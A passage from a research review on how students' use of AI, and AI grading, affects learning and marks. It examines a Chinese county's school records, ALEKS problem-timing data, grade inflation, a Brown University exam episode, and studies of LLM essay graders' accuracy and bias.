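| Contractor and Reyes | Explained, sometimes wrote | Up to 35 minutes | Same day; a week later | +0.28; +0.21 |
| Kestin and colleagues | Taught the lesson | Student's choice | After the lesson | +0.63 or more |
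| Shen and Tamkin | Student's choice | No significant saving | After the task | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | Student's choice | Student's choice | 45 days later | −0.68 |
| Balepur and colleagues | Wrote the code | Up to 50 minutes | Right after the task | Below −0.8 (comprehension) |

The results in this table depend more on whether students used AI as a tutor or delegated work to it than on anything else. Students did better where AI mainly explained things and worse where it mainly supplied the answer or the code. The best evidence is still the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, which involved the same model, school and exam. Barcaui's result fits this pattern only if those students delegated a lot. Tools called tutors don't always help, since the AI tutor in the trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues lowered final grades.

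Study time matters too. The Middlebury students had little reason to finish early, unlike the students in the Chinese study who finished their homework quickly. But lost study time can't be the whole explanation, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment saved no significant amount of time and still learned less.

The delay before the test explains less of the difference between these results than one might expect. The loss in the Turkish study appeared within the same lesson, and the gain in the Middlebury study was still there after a week, though it may have been shrinking. Only Barcaui waited more than a month to test students.

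The kind of learning may also matter. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain. The Turkish students and the developers were learning skills, which they may have needed to practice themselves. This is only a guess, because Barcaui's students were learning concepts and still did worse with AI. Researchers could test it by giving the same students the same AI for both kinds of task.

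All of these experiments used models that are now old. The Turkish and Harvard tutors used GPT-4, the Middlebury students had GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4.1. Their age might not matter much for tutoring. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no detectable difference between versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the better one. It matters more for delegation. A Turkish student who copied from GPT-4 got a wrong answer about half the time and so had some reason to check. Current agents can complete almost any written assignment, but none of these experiments gave students an agent that could sign in to a course and do the whole week's work. The loss from delegating could well be larger today, but nobody has measured it with such an agent.

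These experiments also cover only students' use of AI, not the effects of AI grading. Contractor and Reyes had a language model rate essays alongside human graders, but only to measure the essays' quality, and none of the experiments varied whether students expected a person or an AI to grade their work. A simple experiment could give every student access to an agent, tell a randomly chosen half that only AI will grade the assignment, and test whether that half delegates more and scores lower on an unaided test. It would provide the most direct evidence yet on whether AI grading encourages students to delegate their work to AI.

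### A large average, retracted

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 51 papers on ChatGPT in education. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, which would put the average student using it ahead of about 81 percent of students without it. Based on these results, they suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

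The journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted the paper on April 22, 2026. By then readers had opened it about 492,000 times and other works had cited it 270 times, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). The retraction note, which the National Education Policy Center quotes, mentions "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without listing them. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, an earlier critique, describes many mistakes in the figures that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting.

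The result might have been unreliable even if the copying had been correct. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi had pointed out that Wang and Fan did not assess the quality of the 51 studies, and that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each of two groups, an effect has to reach nearly 0.5 SD to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those that found large effects, and pooling them will produce a large average whatever the true effect is.

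Conclusions that relied on the retracted number now need other support, but the retraction isn't evidence that ChatGPT harms learning. Other published papers still report large average benefits. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* reports a benefit of 0.609 SD from 29 studies, some of which did not assign students at random. The benefit was about three times as large for students who managed their own learning well as for those who didn't, which is worrying if the second group is also more likely to delegate work to AI.

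Contractor and Reyes set a stricter standard for their own comparison, counting only randomised experiments in which students took the test without AI. Across 14 such studies besides theirs, the average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is less than a quarter of Wang and Fan's figure, but nearly twice the median effect of 0.10 in a large review of educational trials. However, many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors or limit what students can ask for, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot at home for an assignment due the next morning.

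## Long-run records of homework and exams

### Comparing changes instead of scores

Most experiments with AI last an hour or two, and the researchers choose the tool. School and university records cover years of ordinary homework, which students did with whatever AI they liked. But nobody assigned that AI at random, so researchers need another way to separate its effect from everything else that differs between students who use it and students who don't. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change instead of how well they score. It needs four numbers, invented here:

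| | September | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who start using AI in October | 72 | 62 | −10 |
| Students who never use AI | 68 | 65 | −3 |

The AI users went from 4 points ahead of the non-users to 3 points behind in March, so the March gap alone understates the estimated effect of AI. The users lost 10 points, but the non-users also lost 3, perhaps because the spring exam was harder. Subtracting the non-users' loss gives an estimated effect of −10 − (−3) = −7 points.

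This is right only if the users would also have lost 3 points without AI, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether the two groups' scores moved together before anyone started using AI. This check can miss other causes. If a student's parents separate in October and the student starts using AI the same month, researchers using this method would attribute the whole slump to AI.

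### Thirty months in one Chinese county

The largest study of this kind comes from a county of over a million people in central China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months of school records. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and, if so, when they had started. Almost none had used it in 2022, and about 80 percent were using it by the survey. Because students started in different months, the researchers compared each month's starters with students who never used AI.

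The bureau also supplied marks for weekly homework, which students opened and submitted on a website that recorded the times, and for monthly closed-book exams. Scores here are percentages of the average among students not yet using AI:

| Outcome | Change | How long after starting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
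| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High school entrance exam (Zhongkao) | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam (Gaokao) | −18% | 2 years or more |

Monthly exam scores took about six months to reach their low point. Entrance exam scores fell more slowly, probably because these exams cover several years of material, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. Across all AI users, including recent starters, the loss on both entrance exams averaged about 7 percent.

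A loss this large could still go unnoticed. Teachers usually see a student's marks in one subject, where drops of this size happen fairly often without AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score across the county by only 3.4 percent by June 2024, when few students used it, and by 9.9 percent a year later. Parents could see exam results in every subject, but they could also see homework marks going up.

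### Why 1.4 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.7

The 20 percent fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares it with the gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring measured in a leading study in Nigeria.

Much of the difference comes from the unit. The 1.4 SD figure uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so these averages vary much less than scores in any one subject. The averages have a standard deviation of 14.7, compared with 25 to 32 for most single subjects. A fall of 20 is therefore 1.4 SD for the averages, but only about 0.7 SD for a single subject with a standard deviation of 29. Most other studies test a single subject, so 0.7 SD is the better figure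 to compare with theirs. It is still more than twice the Nigerian gain.

Percentages can mislead too. Strömberg and colleagues call their result comparable to the 17 percent loss in the Turkish experiment. For maths alone, they found a loss of 22 percent, or 0.84 SD, which is over four times the Turkish loss in standard deviations. The difference is much larger in standard deviations than in percentages because, as in the comparison with the software developers, the Turkish scores were much more spread out relative to their average.

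The losses also varied between subjects and students:

| Group | Loss on monthly exams |
|---|---|
| Politics, geography and other social sciences | 27% |
| Science and maths | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Grades 7–9 | 24% |
| Grades 10–12 | 17% |
| Top third before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third before AI | 16% |
| Up to an hour of AI a week | 5% |
| Five hours of AI or more a week | 30% |

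Most experiments have tested maths, programming or languages, so they may have missed the subjects where delegation does the most harm. The gap between younger and older students matters for colleges. Teachers in the county said that the older students did more of their work under supervision and used AI less freely. Undergraduates do most of their work alone, so if supervision protected the older students, undergraduates may be closer to the younger group in this respect, though they are older and chose their subjects.

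### Nineteen missing minutes

Strömberg and colleagues used the time students spent on assignments to infer whether they had outsourced them to AI, because the records don't include what students typed into a chatbot. Students without AI nearly always took at least 50 minutes on an assignment. More than half of AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes, got very high homework marks, and did very badly in exams. The researchers classed anyone who took under 50 minutes as outsourcing homework, and anyone who took under 45 as outsourcing it fully. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent took under 50 minutes and 50 percent took under 45.

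Homework marks also stopped predicting exam marks in the usual way. Students without AI did better in exams if their homework was better, but among AI users with above-average homework, those with better homework did worse. The average time for these AI users fell from 62 minutes at a homework score of 100 to 43 minutes at 120. Similarly, in the Bayes example, a pass became slight evidence that a student didn't know the material. A teacher in this county who used the best homework to identify the strongest students would often have picked the wrong ones.

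AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. These AI users had not been unusually strong students before, and their homework marks were higher than the non-users', so they were probably using AI for the homework and still learning from it. But AI also seems to have eliminated the longest sessions, since no AI user was averaging more than 65 minutes six months after starting.

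The time saved looks too small to explain the whole drop in exam scores. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of total study time, while scores fell by 20 percent. Students may learn much more per hour from homework than from sitting in class, because homework makes them practise recalling and using what they have heard. Those who delegate weekend homework may also delegate smaller tasks during the week, which the website didn't record. A student who hasn't practised last week's material may also learn less from this week's lesson.

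### Could something else explain the fall?

Before they diverged, AI users and non-users had similar family backgrounds, and their exam scores differed by about 0.2 percent, so it is unlikely that the later gap arose simply because weak students chose AI. Scores also fell by 23 percent on county-wide papers, which were the same for every school, so the decline did not come just from teachers writing harder exams for classes that used AI a lot. This result also helps address a concern in Henkel (2026), *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, that the study provides little information about the quality of the exams. Scores on the entrance exams, which expert panels outside the schools write and mark, fell as well.

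Students who were already slipping are a harder problem. Demombynes gives the example of children whose parents leave to work in another province. Their marks tend to drop, and they might turn to AI because nobody is at home to help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large drops are extremely rare without AI, and that only five non-users ever lost 20 percent over a comparable period. Demombynes concludes that outside shocks probably played a very minor role, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. But five is surprisingly few, since illness and trouble at home would probably cause more large drops than that among thousands of teenagers. Other researchers should check the underlying records.

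The weakest part of the study is the starting dates, which students supplied from memory. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. The researchers point out that if students had reported starting later than they did, exam scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. But students answered in June 2025, when they already knew how their exams had gone, and this could have led to a different error. A student trying to remember when they began using an app might have chosen the term when their marks fell. Scores would then appear to fall sharply right after the reported date, whatever the cause.

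Some of the reported start dates are odd. One group said they had started using generative AI in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which China then blocked. The students with records from that time were in grades 7 and 10. By early 2023, this group's exam scores were down about 25 percent. A few may have used an older tool, or got around the block once ChatGPT was out, but it is hard to see how they delegated homework so thoroughly in so many subjects. Either the dates are wrong or something besides AI lowered these scores.

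This affects one of the study's more hopeful results, that the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting. The loss shrank by a similar amount when they followed only the October 2022 group, but that group's start dates are the hardest to believe. The two-year entrance exam losses also depend on students who say they started by mid-2023, when few in the county used AI.

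The study is good evidence that delegating homework lowers exam scores, partly because the Turkish experiment found the same pattern with random assignment. It is weaker evidence of the size of the loss, and it comes from one county where classes have 50 to 60 students and much depends on two exams. Researchers could get firmer dates by asking students for permission to use their account records, and if the loss still appeared, most of these doubts would be resolved.

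### Is the problem AI or too little study?

Commentators disagree about the results for students who kept up their homework time. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, blames AI and the adults who won't keep it from teenagers, and stresses that about half of users had essentially stopped doing their own homework after five months. The economist Roman Sheremeta reads the same data differently. "The tool was not the variable. The effort was," he writes in *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (2026).

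Comparing students who studied for equally long tests whether an hour of study with AI teaches as much as an hour without it, and on that comparison AI did no visible harm. But it can't show what happens when teenagers get AI, because study time is the main thing AI changed. Riley objects to controlling for study time on these grounds, and he is right about the overall effect. Even the AI users who kept up their hours did no better in exams than non-users.

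Riley overstates the damage, however. He writes that overall performance on the high school entrance exam had fallen 24 percent by June 2025. That was the estimate for students who had used AI for at least two years, but the average among all users was about 7 percent.

Sheremeta's reading is more useful for deciding what to do, since a school can't remove AI from students' phones but can sometimes make sure they do the work. Keeping students at their desks for an hour may not be enough. Those who kept up their homework time did so by choice or because a parent was watching, and Strömberg and colleagues warn that others might spend a compulsory hour using AI just as badly. An experiment could give every class the same supervised homework hour with AI available, and teach some randomly chosen classes how to study with it. Time was the problem if exam scores recovered in all the classes, but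 if they recovered only in the trained classes, students had also needed to learn how to use that time.

### Word problems and graphs

The Chinese results depend on knowing who used AI and when. Rismanchian and colleagues avoided this by comparing types of problem instead of types of student. They used records from the maths program ALEKS, which has more than four million users a year. A student can paste an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Its graph problems are much harder to delegate, because the student has to read a plot on the screen and move parts of it. If students had become faster or lazier in general, they should have sped up on both types of problem.

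Researchers examined 3.2 million records of students working on topics between 2015 and 2025. From ChatGPT's release onwards, college students sped up only on word problems. Their time on these fell by 2.8 percent a quarter compared with graph problems, which compounds to 26.9 percent over eleven quarters.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
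| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

This is what one would expect if AI were responsible, because older students do more work alone and with less supervision. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graphs, so allowing for that trend would make the later fall larger.

Comparing supervised and unsupervised tests provides another check. More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in maths courses, and some students take the test under a proctor while others take it at home. At home, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems. Under proctoring it didn't change, and the data rule out a change of more than about 3 percent in either direction. It is hard to think of a reason other than AI why only unsupervised students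 would speed up, and only on the problems a chatbot can do.

### From odds to percentages

Rismanchian and colleagues also examined whether students still knew how to do the problems. Many students take the placement test, practise in ALEKS, and then take the test again. Each test has 30 questions. One is assigned at random, and the program picks most of the others based on the student's performance. Using only the random questions in proctored tests, the researchers found that the odds of a correct answer on a word problem had fallen by 25 percent relative to graph problems by the end of the eleven quarters.

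Odds are easy to confuse with percentages. If students get 80 of every 100 questions right, the odds of a right answer are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A 25 percent fall in the odds brings them to 3 to 1, which means 75 right out of 100, a drop of 5 percentage points.

Some coverage made the drop four times as large. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a reprint of a Hechinger Report column by Jill Barshay, reports that correct answers fell from about 80 percent to about 60 and calls this roughly a 25 percent reduction in the odds. That fall would take the odds from 4 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, a reduction of 62.5 percent. The mix-up may have happened because 60 is 25 percent less than 80. Neither number appears in the paper's text, but the column credits a chart in the paper that plots the raw share of correct answers each year, and Barshay may have read them off it. Raw yearly averages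 can differ from an estimate that adjusts for which questions came up and for changes on graph problems, so a 20-point drop on the chart can't be described as a 25 percent fall in the odds.

The estimate is also imprecise. The random questions produced only 6,698 proctored answers, a tiny share of the data, and the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.98 times their former level. A group of students that used to get 80 percent right could now get between 69 percent and just under 80. In one of the researchers' checks, which randomly shuffled the labels on the problems, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), though a version that accounted for difficulty met it.

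In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems. With the same starting point of 80 percent correct, that would be a rise to 88 percent. A college that relied on these tests would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems when they were getting worse.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on proctored ones. This goes slightly too far, since the rise and the fall could have different causes. Students may get better marks at home because they use AI during the test, and worse marks under proctoring because they read less well than earlier students did, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The data on practice time make AI the more likely cause of both, but those data come from different students. Nobody has followed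 individual students to see whether those who delegate practice problems to AI then give wrong answers in the exam room. ALEKS could do this, which would be a much stronger test.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company could benefit from the recommendation that teachers use more problems that AI can't easily do, because ALEKS contains such problems. But the results cast doubt on ALEKS's assessments, since it may record a topic as mastered when a chatbot answered for the student. The researchers offer anonymised data on request, so others can check the analysis.

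The comparison won't work for much longer. An agentic browser can click and drag, so it may be able to do graph problems too. If students start delegating those, the gap between the two kinds of problem will close, and students could appear to be doing their own work again.

### More A's where homework counts

University grades were rising long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, A grades rose from 24 percent of all grades in 2005 to 60 percent in 2025. To separate AI's effect from this older trend, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) again used difference-in-differences, this time with courses as the groups. The data cover 507,076 grades in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, from autumn 2018 to autumn 2025. Chirikov measured each course's exposure to AI by the share of writing and coding in its August 2022 syllabus, which dates from three months before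 ChatGPT came out.

In courses more exposed to AI, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, about 30 percent above its 2022 level, and the average grade rose by 0.12 points on a four-point scale. A course's share of oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, made no difference.

Chirikov found that grades rose significantly more in courses where homework counted for more. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* puts the difference between courses with a lot of homework and those that relied more on proctored exams at 16 percentage points. If higher grades meant that students were learning more with AI's help, students should also do better in exams, and grades should rise whether a course relies on exams or homework.

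Reports differ on which students benefited. In Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026), Chirikov says, "We have a C student who is now an A student." An article in The Decoder says that A-minus and B-plus grades moved up to A. The university publishes only how many students in each course section got each grade, so nobody can follow an individual student. But if the whole 0.12-point rise in the average grade came from the extra 13 percent of students who got an A, those students gained about 0.9 points on average (0.12 ÷ 0.13), slightly less than the step from B to A. If other students' grades rose too, the new A students gained less. Some C students may well have become A students, but they can't have been typical of the new A students.

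The Texas study did not test what students knew, so it supports the claim that grades have become less informative but does not show that students learned less. Hausman and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chirikov, compared the same students' grades at an Israeli university in courses with take-home work and courses with in-class exams. After ChatGPT was released, grades in the take-home courses rose and bunched together. Chirikov notes that students returned to classrooms after the pandemic at about the same time, and the two types of course may also have adjusted differently to that. This is less of a problem for the Texas study because most of its courses mix homework with exams.

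### An economics class at Brown

A course at Brown University became the best-known example of the gap in 2026. Roberto Serrano, an economist who had taught there for 34 years, had always given exams in the classroom. But Fortune (2026) reported that many students were still too traumatised by a campus shooting in December 2025 to sit in a classroom. Serrano therefore gave the 86 students in his welfare economics course a take-home midterm, with no books or notes allowed. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path forward* (2026) reported that the median score was 98 percent and that 40 students scored 100.

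| | Earlier years | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm average | 65–80% (in person) | 96% (take-home) |
| Final average | Never below 65% | 48.6% (in person) |

The table combines Serrano's figures, which Inside Higher Ed published, as they appear in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). Serrano gave ChatGPT the midterm questions and got answers nearly identical to the students', including a roundabout proof that many students had used where a direct one would do. He then cancelled the midterm marks and announced a proctored final. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine missed the exam, and 19 failed.

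ChatGPT's proof is good evidence that many students used AI on the midterm, but the 47-point gap is a poor measure of how much. Students had unlimited time at home, and a final covers more material than a midterm. Scores can jump on take-home exams even without AI. The blog post *No! You’re saying students cheat?* gives an instructor's account of this happening when exams moved online during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. On the other hand, Serrano had made the take-home exam harder than usual. The students who dropped out or stayed away may also have been the least prepared, in which case the whole class would have averaged less than 48.6.

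If students had cheated on the midterm but otherwise studied as usual, they should have done about as well on the final as earlier classes did. They did much worse, which suggests that many had also been delegating the coursework. The Herald reported that economics professors had noticed unusually high homework scores as well. But some students in the class could hardly bear to sit in an exam room, and two had been among the wounded, and nobody can say how much this contributed to the lower scores.

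### AI graders in the same records

These records cover years in which students delegated work to AI, but none of them show whether instructors used AI to grade. ALEKS marks answers right or wrong automatically, and two people independently mark each question on the Chinese entrance exams, so AI graders can't explain the losses in either. They could explain part of the rise in A's in Texas. Instructors who grade with AI are most likely to use it for essays and code, and it affects the final grade most in courses where homework carries the most weight. If AI graders are more generous than people, they would have increased A's in the same courses where Chirikov found an increase, even if students had kept writing everything themselves.

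The records also can't show whether students' use of AI encourages teachers to use it, or the reverse. Strömberg and colleagues found that non-users' exam scores didn't depend on how many classmates used AI, which is some evidence that students' AI use doesn't harm their classmates' learning, but they had no data on how teachers marked. A student in any of these studies may have delegated an essay to AI because nobody seemed to be reading it or because it was due at midnight, and the marks would look the same either way.

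Canvas may soon provide the missing data. Colleges will switch on its Grading Assistance at different times, much as the Chinese students started using AI in different months. Researchers could compare courses before and after the switch with similar courses that never had the tool, using essay marks, scores on proctored exams, and the time students spend with each assignment open. They could have people re-mark a sample of old and new essays without knowing which were which. If the AI gave the new essays higher marks but the human markers thought them no better than the old ones, the AI would be inflating grades. If students began finishing essays faster after the switch and did worse in proctored exams, that would be the first large-scale evidence that AI grading leads students to delegate more.

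## Tests of AI as a grader, including of AI-written work

School and university records can't show how much of the rise in marks comes from AI graders, but researchers can test how these graders behave by giving them work that people have already marked. Most of these tests cover only instructors' use of AI, because the work comes from students who were supposed to write it themselves. In a few, AI also wrote the work.

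### How to check an AI grader

An AI grader usually gets the question, the rubric and the student's text in one message, and returns a mark with comments. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each rubric criterion, so that bad spelling couldn't affect the mark for argument.

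Researchers mostly use three measures to compare the results with human marks. Correlation reaches 1 when the two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step. Exact agreement is the share of work that gets the same mark from both. The average difference shows whether the AI is generous or harsh overall. A grader can do perfectly on one measure and badly on another, as five invented marks show:

| Essay | Human | Generous AI grader | Cautious AI grader |
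|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| B | 55 | 63 | 58 |
| C | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| D | 65 | 73 | 62 |
| E | 70 | 78 | 64 |
| Correlation with human | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact agreement | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average difference | | +8 | 0 |

Both AI graders' marks correlate perfectly with the human's. The generous grader gives every essay 8 marks too many, which an instructor could fix by subtracting 8. The cautious grader is right on average, but it marks the best essay 6 too low and the worst 6 too high.

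Human markers disagree too. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30 percent. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5 percent of essays in 2023 and 8.5 percent in 2024. Few students appealed, but more than half of those who did got a higher mark. A reasonable test of an AI grader is therefore whether its marks differ from one person's by more than a second person's would, rather than whether they match every time.

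### Current models

Deborah Talmi, a psychologist at Cambridge, and colleagues at three British universities tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 undergraduate psychology essays. They tried out different prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one for each model. Some prompts included the full rubric and the expected spread of marks. The results, in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, show how often the AI put an essay in the same degree class as the human examiners:

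| University | Essays | Conditions | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Supervised exams | 63% |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% |

Weighted by the number of essays, that is about 44 percent. The researchers suspect that the AI did best at Cambridge because the marks there varied least. If examiners gave 60 of 100 essays an upper second, a program that gave every essay an upper second would match them 60 percent of the time, so the 63 percent is less impressive than it looks. The 35 percent for coursework is more worrying, because that is where instructors are most likely to want help. Students handed in these essays between 2022 and 2025, so some of the coursework may contain AI text.

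The same Claude model got much better results when it marked an exam. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, to mark a handwritten computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The students wrote in both Arabic and English. After a single instruction, the agent read the marking scheme, divided nearly all of the 60 papers among ten copies of itself, and finished in about 45 minutes.

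AlGhamdi had already marked some of the papers without seeing the AI's marks. On 20 of them, the correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.97, and the AI's totals averaged 0.68 marks higher on a 20-mark scale. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because some human and AI marks changed when AlGhamdi compared the two sets and looked again at the disagreements. Eight of the human marks rose to match the AI's. On another 15 papers, where no marks changed, the correlation was 0.95 and the AI's totals averaged 1.18 marks higher. No second person marked any of the papers, so it is unclear how much a colleague's marks would have differed from AlGhamdi's.

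Even the smaller gap matters near a grade boundary. For about 95 percent of papers like the first 20, the AI's total would fall between 0.66 marks below AlGhamdi's and 2.01 marks above it. The pass mark was 10, so a student who would get 9 from AlGhamdi could easily pass with the AI. AlGhamdi told the agent to flag any total within two marks of a boundary. The boundaries were 10, 14 and 17, so this rule covers every total from 8 to 19, and the agent flagged 46 of the 60 papers.

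The agent gave the same mark as AlGhamdi on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but on only 11 of 20 drawings. It also sometimes gave credit for keywords. When one question asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about refresh rates and frame rates, the agent tended to reward correct definitions even if the student hadn't addressed the advice.

Both tests included Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference in results probably comes more from the work being graded than from the model. Grading with a marking scheme that lists the points worth half a mark each requires much less judgement than grading a psychology essay.

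### Older and smaller models

Karjus and colleagues had models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mark 1,545 essays from trial runs of Estonia's ninth- and twelfth-grade exams out of 27 points. Depending on the model, 46 to 68 percent of the ninth-grade totals and 36 to 55 percent of the twelfth-grade totals fell within the human range. That range was wide because it ran from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones. Their conclusion that the models were "always staying within the human score range" contradicts these results.

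The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4.1 gave twelfth-graders an average of 4.68 points more than human graders did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ninth-graders 3.66 points fewer. A university that switched models could therefore change students' marks unintentionally.

The results least favourable to AI graders come from Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements most. On two sets of American school essays, the two human raters scored 0.72 with each other, while none of the six models reached 0.30 with a human. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, and the newer ones were not consistently better. One model's marks correlated with human marks at 0.57 on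 one set of essays, so, like the invented graders, it was better at ranking essays than at marking them.

All of these models were used without extra training. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, first trained Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model, on 480 essays marked by people. The model then reached a kappa of 0.70 on 12,100 essays about other topics from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Those essays were scored in only three broad bands, so the two kappas are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training helped a great deal.

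Even without training, a few human marks can improve the results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models were often harsher than people on grammar and conventions, and that very small human-marked samples were often enough for graders to detect and correct this. Errors in judging higher-order qualities typically took much larger samples to detect. Correcting scores by a constant would fix the generous grader in the invented example but would not help the cautious one.

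### The pull towards middle marks

The models tested by the Cambridge team behaved much like the cautious grader. On average, each model gave essays that examiners had marked at 75 several points less, and essays marked at 50 several points more. The models agreed with examiners most often on marks from the upper 50s to the low 60s. Mathew and colleagues found the same tendency toward middle marks in most of their comparisons.

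Part of this would happen with any second marker. An essay with a high mark, such as 75, is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second person would on average give it less. If two people use the same spread of marks and their marks correlate at 0.72, as the raters' did for the American essays, an essay that the first puts 10 points above average will tend to get about 7 points above average from the second. A fair test would compare the AI's marks for top essays with a second person's marks, but these studies compare them with the same marks that were used to identify the top essays.

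But the AI marks are also bunched overall, which this effect can't explain. Gayed's model put 60 percent of essays in the middle band, compared with 54 percent for human raters. By contrast, Claude Code's totals on the computer graphics exam were almost as spread out as AlGhamdi's, perhaps because the marking scheme was detailed.

Bunching weakens the reward for good work. If a 75 becomes a 70 and a 50 becomes a 55, a 25-point difference shrinks to 15. In the effort model, students learned less and were more tempted to delegate when the reward for quality was weaker. No experiment has tested whether real students respond this way.

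### What AI graders do well

Karjus and colleagues spent about $20 to mark all the ninth-grade Estonian essays nine times with GPT-4.1. AlGhamdi estimates that an instructor can take several days to mark an exam for 60 to 100 students. Faster marking also helps students, because comments are more useful while they still remember writing the essay.

AI graders are usually consistent as well. When Claude Code marked 15 papers again a week later, its totals changed by 0.78 marks on average, and no student crossed a grade boundary. A tired instructor might be less consistent. But Claude Code's first marks differed from AlGhamdi's by 1.45 on average, so it partly repeated its own errors. Checking with a second model would catch fewer of these errors than one might hope, because the Cambridge team's models gave marks much closer to each other's than to the examiners'.

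The time saved depends on how much a person still has to check. AlGhamdi describes a test at ETH Zürich in which Gerd Kortemeyer and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark the open-ended part of a calculus exam. The AI's marks accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks. Keeping only the high-confidence AI marks raised this to 95 percent but left people to mark about 70 percent of the items.

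The Cambridge researchers suggest using AI as a second marker. An examiner would still mark every essay, and if the AI's mark was very different, the essay would go to another examiner. This might catch cases like the Estonian essay that got 19 points from one marker and zero from another, but it would not save much time.

### Writing style and first language

Instructors can tell an AI grader to ignore style, but it may not do so. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers to questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each one in three ways, trying to keep the content the same. They asked two older open models to mark every version out of 10 and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. The rewritten essays still lost marks:

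| Essay rewritten with | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In maths and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero, presumably because the models could check whether the answer was right. There were only 20 original essays, and an argument can lose some precision when it is rewritten in slang. Human graders did not mark the rewritten versions, so they might have taken off as many marks as the models did.

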